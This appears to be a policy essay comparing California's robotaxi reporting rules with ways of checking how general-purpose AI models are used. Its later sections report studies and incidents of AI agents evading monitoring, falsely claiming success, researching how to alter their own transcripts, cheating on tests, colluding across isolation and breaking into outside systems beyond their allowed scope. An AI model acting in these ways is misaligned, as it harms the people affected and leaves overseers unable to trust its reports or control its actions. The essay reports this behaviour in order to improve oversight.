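The California DMV dropped the count of takeovers because it "did not provide meaningful safety insights". The count included routine and precautionary takeovers as well as dangerous ones. Companies now report a takeover during testing only if it responds to a system failure, meaning a malfunction that prevents the system from driving reliably. They can't omit a failure on the grounds that a simulation predicted no crash would have followed.

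The new measure removes a lot of noise, but it gives companies more discretion. Suppose a test driver grabs the wheel because the car is heading into a coned-off lane, although all its sensors and computers are working. The old rule would have counted that takeover. Under the new one, the company has to decide whether misreading the cones was a malfunction. The form lists construction as a possible cause, which suggests the Department wants some of these cases reported. It would be safer to require a report whenever a takeover prevents a traffic violation, whatever the cause.

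This measure is of little use for robotaxis in commercial service, because they have nobody in the driver's seat to take over. The table shows what each of the main records covers and misses.

| Record | What it covers | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| System-failure report | Takeovers after a malfunction | Errors the company doesn't class as malfunctions; cars with nobody to take over |
| Immobilisation report | Driverless cars that stop and need intervention | Cars that drive on by themselves; cars that should have stopped and didn't |
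| Braking-event report, for test permits | Braking at more than 5 m/s² for at least half a second that cuts speed by 3 m/s or more, on roads with limits of 35 mph and up | Cars that never brake; slower streets; commercial service |
| Data recorder | Sensor data from at least 30 seconds before a collision | Exits without a collision; events after the impact |
| Federal crash report | Crashes with the driving system in use | Near misses; blocked ambulances; exits without a crash |
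| Police notice of noncompliance | Traffic violations that an officer sees | Violations that no officer sees |

The braking threshold is about half the acceleration of gravity, which a passenger would notice. The company must also report what the car was braking for, including "no recognized object", so the reports could reveal cars that brake for things that aren't there. But a car that drives smoothly into a closed lane would not trigger a report.

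Companies must keep the recorder's data for three years in a read-only format. Thirty seconds of data covers just over half a mile at 65 mph, so it might show a car inside a construction zone but not how the car got there.

The current federal crash-reporting order, the June 2025 version of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's (NHTSA) Standing General Order, requires companies to report crashes in which the driving system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. They must report serious crashes within five days and lesser ones monthly if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000. The technology-law blog Inside Global Tech points out that California's reports overlap with these. But California has written the June 2025 requirements into its own rules, so companies there would still have to report if NHTSA withdrew the order.

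A police notice is valuable because it comes from a witness outside the company. The company must pass it to the Department within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marks it for priority review.

### The event nobody has to report

None of these records is a list of ODD exits. Manufacturers certify that their cars are designed to be incapable of driving themselves outside the ODD, but California doesn't require a routine report when a car does so. The California DMV can ask about an exit after receiving a credible report from an agency or a member of the public. If asked, the company must then identify every incident of the same type, with times, coordinates and software versions. The DMV could therefore discover a fleet-wide problem from one resident's video, but it might not learn of an exit that nobody noticed.

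Companies in commercial service must also report each car's autonomous mileage every quarter. That fills part of the gap left by the federal crash data, but the mileage isn't broken down by road type, so the public still can't use it to calculate a crash rate for freeways alone.

In January, Senator Markey's office (2026) announced the AV Safety Data Act, a bill that would require national reporting of mileage, injuries and unplanned stoppages. A stop in a travel lane would count as an unplanned stoppage if the car needed a remote operator's help to proceed. The bill also covers systems that a human driver supervises.

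### What Cruise told the regulators

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the street and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact, and the car steered towards the kerb, dragging her underneath it for about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

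Cruise's staff met city, state and federal officials the next day and set out to show them a video of the crash. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles later said it had seen only the part up to the first stop and had learned of the dragging from another agency. Lawyers hired by Cruise found that staff had tried to play the full video but a poor internet connection had interfered in some meetings. The staff knew about the dragging but didn't mention it aloud. Cruise also left it out of its early written reports to NHTSA.

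On 24 October the Department suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars, partly because it found that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise then stopped its driverless service nationwide. It later agreed to pay $112,500 to settle with the California Public Utilities Commission, $1.5 million to settle with NHTSA, and a $500,000 criminal fine for filing a false report. The total of about $2.1 million was small for a company on which General Motors had spent billions, and losing the permits did far more damage. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

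Under section 228.24, the current rule that most directly addresses this case, the Department may suspend a permit immediately if a company has misrepresented safety information. After 30 days' notice, it may also act against misleading information in any submission, including information that misleads by omission, so a company that let a broken video "speak for itself" would have a weak defence.

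But the Department had a similar power to suspend in 2023, and its difficulty was finding out what had happened. Section 228.34 now requires companies to send it their full federal crash reports, which would not have been enough, since Cruise's early reports omitted the dragging. The data recorder might not have helped either, because it only has to cover the 30 seconds before the collision. The Department can demand further video and sensor data, but it has to know there is something to ask about. A better rule would require the car to keep recording until someone reaches it, and the company to send the recording unedited after any serious injury.

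### Cars that count as supervised

California's requirements apply to systems that perform the whole driving task while they are on, which are Level 3 or above on SAE's scale. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while a person watches the road. The developer of a Level 2 system doesn't have to declare an ODD to the state, describe a safety case or report immobilisations. The federal crash-reporting order covers Level 2 systems too, but for a narrower set of crashes.

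New York City classified Tesla's Cybercabs as Level 2 in 2026, so they needed no permit. The city said the ones in New York had steering wheels and people in the driver's seats. Elsewhere, Tesla was offering driverless rides in Cybercabs without steering wheels. Matthew Wansley, a law professor at Cardozo School of Law, told Khalifeh that Tesla had "deliberately confused the market" and that its technology was not yet a true automated driving system. If Wansley is right, Level 2 is the correct label, but the city is relying on the people in the driver's seats to notice when the car can't handle a situation.

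California gives companies less control over the label. Its definition of an autonomous vehicle includes one designed "with the goal" of reaching Level 3 or above, and the California DMV may classify a car using any relevant information, including demonstrations and media reports. Companies also may not advertise a car in terms that would lead a reasonable buyer to think it is autonomous when it isn't. These rules make it harder to sell a car as self-driving while telling regulators it is supervised, but they don't cover a system that the developer actually designed for supervision.

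Relying on the driver's supervision is also a poor way to enforce a boundary if the driver can fall asleep. In September 2026 a House Democrat urged NHTSA to act on the misuse of Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving systems (*House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers*, Claims Journal, 2026). Three months earlier, two senators had asked the agency to examine the crash statistics that Tesla publishes for Full Self-Driving (*Senators Ask for Review of Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' Safety Data*, Claims Journal, 2026). Outsiders have little data for checking such figures when a developer doesn't have to report its mileage.

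Lighter rules at Level 2 are defensible, because millions of ordinary cars can stay in their lane and keep their distance from the car ahead, and a full permit process for all of them would be excessive. But a developer could confine a supervised system to the roads it was designed for without that process. The National Transportation Safety Board recommended such limits in 2017, after a Tesla on Autopilot hit a truck crossing a Florida highway, killing the Tesla's driver.

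### Senator Markey's bill

The U.S. Senate's *Stay in Your Lane Act* (2025) would make this a legal duty. Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal introduced the bill on 17 December 2025. It covers any system that can control steering and speed together on a sustained basis, which includes Level 2. The manufacturer would have to do three things:

- define the ODD in which the system is designed to function safely, meaning with "no more than an inconsequential risk"
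- send that definition to NHTSA and publish the same text on its website
- ensure that the system does not operate outside the ODD

A manufacturer that let its system operate outside the ODD could face civil penalties. The bill also adds these duties to the definition of a safety standard in part of federal vehicle law, apparently so that a breach could lead to a recall.

The manufacturer would still choose its own ODD, and no agency would have to approve it. A company could declare an ODD that covers every road in all weather, but it would then be promising that its system was safe in all those conditions. The bill also doesn't specify whether a Level 2 system must be safe by itself or only with an attentive driver. A developer that could assume an attentive driver might declare a very broad ODD, which would defeat much of the bill's purpose. And because the bill doesn't require manufacturers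 to report exits from the ODD, NHTSA would need another source of evidence, such as the data bill.

PolicySoup's *S. 3536 (119th) Congressional Activities* lists the bill as in committee, with no hearings or amendments. If it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Its central idea still seems right, because a published ODD would at least give owners, journalists and courts something to compare with the car's behavior.

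### What an auditor could check from location logs

An outside auditor could test many of a robotaxi company's claims with data that the company already has. California requires driverless cars to have a communication link that carries their location and status. If the log gives each car's position, speed and software version, and whether it was driving itself, the auditor could make these checks:

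1. Compare each position with the approved area, and with the roads and hours in the notice that the company sent to the city.
2. Compare the car's speed with its approved maximum.
3. Match times and places with rain-gauge and radar records to find trips in forbidden weather.
4. Match them with records of road closures and emergency geofences. The log would show whether cars stayed out of a fire scene, although the law requires only that the company send the order within two minutes.
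5. Find long stops in traffic lanes or on rail tracks and compare them with the immobilisation reports.
6. Add up the miles and compare the total with the company's quarterly figure.

The log has to be precise enough to show whether the car crossed its boundary. California's incident reports give coordinates to four decimal places. Each step in the last place is about 11 metres from north to south, roughly the width of three freeway lanes. At that precision, the auditor could show that a car passed a construction site during a closure, but not that it was in the closed lane. The car's own position estimate is usually much more precise. The log also needs frequent entries, because a car at 65 mph travels about 290 metres in ten seconds.

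A company could leave trips out of its log, so the auditor should start with sightings of its cars from sources the company doesn't control, such as toll records, traffic cameras and calls from fire crews, and check that the log includes them. If 5% of the sightings were missing from the log, a random sample of 60 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of the missing ones. So that later edits can be detected, the company could give the auditor a digital fingerprint of each day's log, which would no longer match the log if anyone changed an entry.

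Location logs also reveal where riders live and whom they visit. The auditor could run the checks on the company's computers and take away only the records of apparent violations, without the riders' names. For each one, a few minutes of the car's video should be enough to see whether the cones were there and how the car responded.

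## Checking that a general-purpose model stays within its permitted uses

An auditor can check whether a robotaxi stayed within its permitted area by comparing its location log with a map, but a general-purpose model's log is mostly text, so someone has to read it and judge whether the use was permitted. The developer sees messages from most of its customers, a deployer such as a hospital sees only messages from its own use, and outside assessors see what the developer agrees to show them.

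### The developer's filters and account reviews

The developer of a hosted model can check its use as it happens or afterwards. Classifiers, which are usually smaller models trained to recognise forbidden requests, scan messages as they arrive and can block an answer. In slower account reviews, staff and software look for patterns across many conversations, and the developer can then suspend the customer.

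The security company Gray Swan tests models' safeguards in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026. In those tests, a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons had a 1.4% chance of success against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and a 5.7% chance against Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Safeguards that strong would stop most casual misuse. But if attempts were independent, somebody who made 50 of them against Astra would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once. Account reviews help because 50 such attempts from one customer are conspicuous, even if each looks ambiguous.

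The published evidence for account reviews consists mostly of individual cases. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including fraud, surveillance and biological misuse. Smith (2025) reported in Fortune that Anthropic said in November 2025 it had thwarted a large cyberattack carried out mostly by AI. The reviews evidently catch some serious misuse, but nobody can calculate what share without knowing how many operations they missed.

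Some violations can't be detected from the conversation. Anthropic's terms require a professional to review medical guidance, but that review happens at the hospital after the model has answered, so even a perfect classifier at Anthropic couldn't tell whether a nurse had read the answer. A person can also split a harmful project among several developers, so each sees only a harmless part.

Reviews are weakest for customers whose data the developer doesn't keep. Developers agree not to store some businesses' conversations after answering, and a hospital with confidential records might want such an agreement. A classifier can still check each message as it passes, but nobody at the developer can search past conversations for a problem the classifier wasn't trained to recognise. The developer could record the classifier's alarms without keeping the text of the messages. The hospital would have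 to do the rest of the checking from its own logs.

### Identity checks

A developer can use identity checks to confirm who holds an account, as OpenAI does when it limits its life sciences model to approved organisations and users. These checks make it harder for a suspended customer to return under another name. They also let the developer allow a risky subject for a laboratory while blocking it for everyone else.

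The effect of identity checks is hard to measure, because nobody knows what the people turned away would have done. Knowing who a customer is also doesn't establish what they will use the model for. A verified customer can misuse the model, lend out the account or have the password stolen. In the hospital's case, the developer would verify the hospital but not the patient.

### The deployer's logs

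The hospital can check a chatbot's answer against the discharge letter, the patient's record and the nurses' rota, none of which the developer normally has. The hospital's logs are therefore the best place to look for unintentional mistakes.

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined logs of 8,600 real sessions in which AI agents wrote software, and it gives some idea of what a deployer might find. About 2% of the sessions contained severe evasion of monitoring, and about 2% contained severe misrepresentation of success. Some agents added code to a project's main version without authorisation or falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved it. In one session, an agent deleted a test that it couldn't convert but reported the whole set as converted, so a manager who read only the final summary would have thought the task was complete.

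The measured rate of cheating also depends on how hard someone looks. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) cites an audit by NIST, the US standards agency, that found cheating in 0.3% of the logs from a security benchmark. In the paper's own tests, 37.1% of successful runs involved cheating. The two figures count different things, and probably cover different models, but the gap is too large for a low count to be reassuring without knowing how the auditor got it. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) uses an automated monitor to find cheating and calls its counts lower bounds because the monitor may miss cases.

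A log is also of little use if the system it describes can change it. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that OpenAI agents taking a security test in July 2026 did extensive research on how to alter or delete their own transcripts. A deployer should therefore store logs where its agents can't write to them.

### Whether instructions bind

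Checking matters partly because models don't reliably obey their instructions. The best models of 2025 mostly kept to a simple role in OffTopicEval, but an agent with a task to finish has more reason to break a rule than a chatbot that only has to decline an exam question.

Gray Swan measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. It runs each model through 25 scenarios and averages the share of runs in which the agent cheated. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. The results below come from Gray Swan's tracker and from Faisal (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*.

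| Model | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models (Google) | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Four models with downloadable weights | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The estimates are imprecise. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. But sampling error can't explain the wide range across models. A deployer can't rely on a developer's name either, since Google's models rank both near the top and at the bottom. Gray Swan pays for these tests itself, though it also sells private evaluations to developers.

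The test provides indirect evidence about instructions. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using. That is partly a failure to respect a limit that a sensible colleague would have inferred even if no one had written it down.

Kouremetis tested written instructions more directly by giving 22 models 23 security tasks under three prompts. The strictest prompt listed the forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. It cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still cheated, and four cheated more under an anti-cheating prompt than without one. UK AISI also found models cheating in tests with stated limits. In 475 runs each, GPT-5.4 cheated 14.1% of the time and Claude Opus 4.7 cheated 9.1% of the time, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested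 for cheating cheated*.

Clear instructions are worth writing, and the newest models break them less often, but models can still break them. At a breach rate of 0.8%, an organisation that gave agents 1,000 tasks a day would see eight breaches a day. The real number would probably be lower, because Gray Swan chose scenarios that offer a chance to cheat.

Agents that work together are harder to supervise. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents and varied whether they could see a teammate's cheat. When agents saw a cheat that had been accepted, 94% cheated too, and when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still did. So a deployer that catches an agent breaking a rule should also remove evidence of how it did so from any record that other agents can read.

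### Hard limits on tools

A more reliable method is to put the rule into the software that connects the model to its tools. If an agent tries to cancel a ticket, the software checks that the ticket belongs to the customer and blocks the cancellation if it doesn't, regardless of the model's output.

Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, call such checks symbolic guardrails and tested how many of an agent's rules they can enforce. They collected the rules for three kinds of agent: an airline customer service agent, an in-car voice assistant and a medical records assistant. Ordinary code could enforce 93 (74%) of the 126 rules that applied to the agents' behaviour, and simple checks were enough for 95% of those 93.

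The researchers then ran the agents with the rules written only in the prompt, and again with the checks in place.

| Agent and model | Runs that broke an enforceable rule, prompt only | The same, with checks | Tasks completed, prompt only | The same, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-4o | 52% | 0% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 20% | 0% | 68% | 70% |
| Car, GPT-5 | 21% | 0% | 59% | 72% |
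| Medical records, GPT-5 | 23% | 0% | 59% | 67% |
| Medical records, GPT-5, with a user trying to cause a breach | 62% | 0% | Not measured | Not measured |

The violation counts are zero because the software rejects every action that breaks one of these rules, and the researchers counted only breaches of these rules. More surprisingly, agents completed at least as many tasks with the checks as without them. The airline agent's improvement could be due to chance, but the car assistant's was clear. Hong and colleagues suggest that an agent learns from a refusal what it did wrong and tries again in a permitted way.

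The design of the tools also mattered. When the medical agent had two general tools instead of eight specific ones, it broke rules in 39% of ordinary runs and 78% of hostile ones. Both models are old, and newer ones would presumably break fewer rules, but a deployer still benefits from a check that works with whichever model the developer supplies next.

Code may be able to enforce a smaller share of a hospital's rules. For the medical agent, it could enforce 34 of 57 (60%), and an AI model had written most of those rules. Code couldn't enforce a ban on unsupported information, which is the rule that matters most for a chatbot explaining tablets. The researchers also left out ten enforceable medical rules because they lacked the expertise to fill in details such as the right dosage units, which a hospital pharmacist could supply.

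Limits on an agent's tools fail if somebody sets them up wrongly, or if the agent can do harm with a tool it needs. An agent with view-only access to appointments can't change them, but it could still reveal them to the wrong person.

### What failed in the test incidents of 2026

In 2026, AI models acted on real outside systems during several tests, and the resulting reports give unusually detailed evidence of how checks fail. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) described three cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. Anthropic found the cases by reviewing its own transcripts.

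In September, Anthropic published a fuller assessment and added a fourth case, from January. Its earlier review of about 141,000 transcripts had missed the set of transcripts containing this case. Staff found the case in August while preparing material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts, using an automated scan that flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review, and found no other case of similar severity.

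The enforced boundary failed first, when a misconfiguration left all four tests, which an outside partner had built, connected to the internet even though the models had been told they had no access. The permission boundary was weak because the instructions didn't specify which systems the models could attack, so the remaining safeguard was the models' own judgment. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, while repeatedly writing that it was in a simulation. Anthropic considers that reasoning biased, because the model had clear evidence that the internet was real.

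Anthropic had switched off the safeguards it uses in released products, as is usual in such tests. It later found that one released model's classifiers would have blocked the three main incidents. But a monitor that read the models' reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because it accepted the model's reasoning that nothing real was at stake. A monitor should therefore judge an agent's actions separately from the agent's explanation.

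In another case, no technical limit failed, because UK AISI had deliberately allowed internet access. Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of the 43 runs and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers milder behaviour. Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions on data and on its own web tool, and exploited a basic software flaw. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that in one case a model told a local police department that it might have information about a homicide.

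| Incident | Which boundary failed | Who found or disclosed it | How late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Anthropic security tests | The enforced one, through a misconfiguration; then the models' judgment | Anthropic, from its own transcripts | About seven months for the January case |
| UK AISI's test | The intended scope, with no technical limit behind it | UK AISI | A few weeks: it tested in July and reported on 4 August |
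| False police tip | The model's judgment about a public form | Anthropic | About two months, a delay that the police called "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026) |
| OpenAI's test and the attack on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models | The isolation of the agents from each other and from outside systems | Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July; OpenAI confirmed its part on 21 July | Nine days after the test runs began |

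Anthropic thinks the behaviour in its four security incidents is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to attack anything and the product safeguards are on. This is a fair point about severity, but it applies less well to the October cases, some of which came from everyday internal use. It also has little bearing on how long detection takes. Anthropic had full transcripts, capable staff and every reason to look, yet it took seven months to find a break-in. If the transcripts had belonged to a customer whose data it doesn't keep, it could not have found the break-in by searching.

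Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic has since cut live web access for its internal evaluations. Like Waymo's withdrawal from freeways, this broad block didn't depend on the system's own judgment.

### Outside assessors

Most of the evidence about these incidents comes from the companies whose models caused them. Outside assessors can correct that if they get enough access. To investigate the Hugging Face incident, two METR staff members and a contractor worked at OpenAI for six days. Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that 700 of the agents had joined the attack. The agents' main aim seems to have been to understand how the test scored them, rather than to steal the answers.

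OpenAI first planned a two-day visit. It invited the assessors back twice after they raised questions about the data, and gave them a more complete set of transcripts. It also decided which dates they could examine. The assessment did not cover earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's own investigation, or its plans for fixing the problem. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, for its experiments.

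Both companies made longer arrangements that autumn. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff had access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The table compares these arrangements with the powers of California's DMV.

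| | METR at Anthropic | Four assessors at OpenAI | California's DMV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where its access comes from | An agreement with the company | Agreements with the company | State law |
| What it can see | Much of what an employee can | What falls within each agreed scope | A description of the safety case, required reports, and more data on demand |
| What it can publish | Its own findings; Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions | Its own findings; OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays | Its own orders, without the company's consent |
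| What it can do about a breach | Report it | Report it | Restrict or suspend the permit |

The assessors may well learn more than the DMV does, because an engineer who can question staff and read transcripts is better placed to find a weak safeguard than an official who receives a summary. They are comparable to bank examiners only in their access. Bank examiners report to an agency that can order a bank to change, while METR has no power to give Anthropic orders. If Cruise had misled such an assessor in 2023, the assessor could have written about it, but Cruise's cars would have stayed on the road.

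Publication is still a real sanction for a company that depends on customers' trust. It would be stronger if assessors could take serious findings, including the redacted parts, to an official with the power to restrict the model. But neither arrangement checks on deployers. For example, an assessor at OpenAI's offices won't notice that a hospital has stopped staffing its night desk.

### Models that anyone can download

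The developer can't watch a downloaded model in use, so it has to rely on limits it built in before release. Users can often weaken those limits with further training.

Moonshot, a Chinese developer, tried one such limit in October 2026 by removing material about cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro. This cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). Its failure rate doubled, but it still scored far above its predecessor's 33%. General programming skill probably makes up for much of the missing material, and someone who has that material could add it back.

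Outsiders can verify this kind of limit, which gives it one advantage over a usage policy. Anyone with enough computing power can test the exact weights Moonshot released, and the company can't change the copies people already have. Testers can establish what the model can do, but not what anyone is using it for.

A cooperative deployer can still show how it uses a downloaded model. The hospital could keep its own logs, put hard limits on the tools, and let an auditor confirm from a digital fingerprint that the hospital is running the same weights it tested. In some ways it would be easier to audit than a customer of a hosted model. But the hospital would have to do the developer's monitoring as well as its own, and judging by the downloadable models in Gray Swan's test, its model may need more monitoring than a hosted one.

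These checks don't work on users who want to stay hidden. Companies that rent out computers may know who is paying but usually don't know what the model is doing, and many downloaded models run on private machines. For these users, the developer's decision to release the model is the last effective decision about permitted uses.

### What a report would have to record

Robotaxi companies in California have to report certain failures, such as cars that stop and need help. A similar duty for models would need to record at least the following:

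- the version of the model, and the deployer's instructions, tools and permissions at the time
- which limit failed, who had set it, and whether anyone had switched off a safeguard
- what the model did, and whom it affected
- when the event happened, when somebody noticed it, and when the company reported it
- whether a monitor, an employee, a user or an injured party noticed it
- how many records the company searched for similar events, and which ones it couldn't search because it hadn't kept them
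- how much people used the system over the same period, so that others can calculate a rate

The duty should cover tests and internal use as well as products on sale. All the incidents in the table above happened during tests or internal use, so none of them would have been recorded if the duty had covered only products.

Deployers, as well as developers, should have to report errors, because a developer may have the record of a conversation while the hospital treats the patient's stroke. A hospital could report a dangerous dosing error within days and publish, every few months, the share of sampled answers in which a pharmacist found a mistake. Reporting every wrong answer would make the serious cases hard to find. The report needn't include the patient's words if the hospital keeps them for an investigator.

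Such reports would still depend on somebody noticing an error. Regular samples reduce that problem for a willing deployer, since they can reveal errors that nobody complained about. With a downloaded model, only the deployer could file a report.
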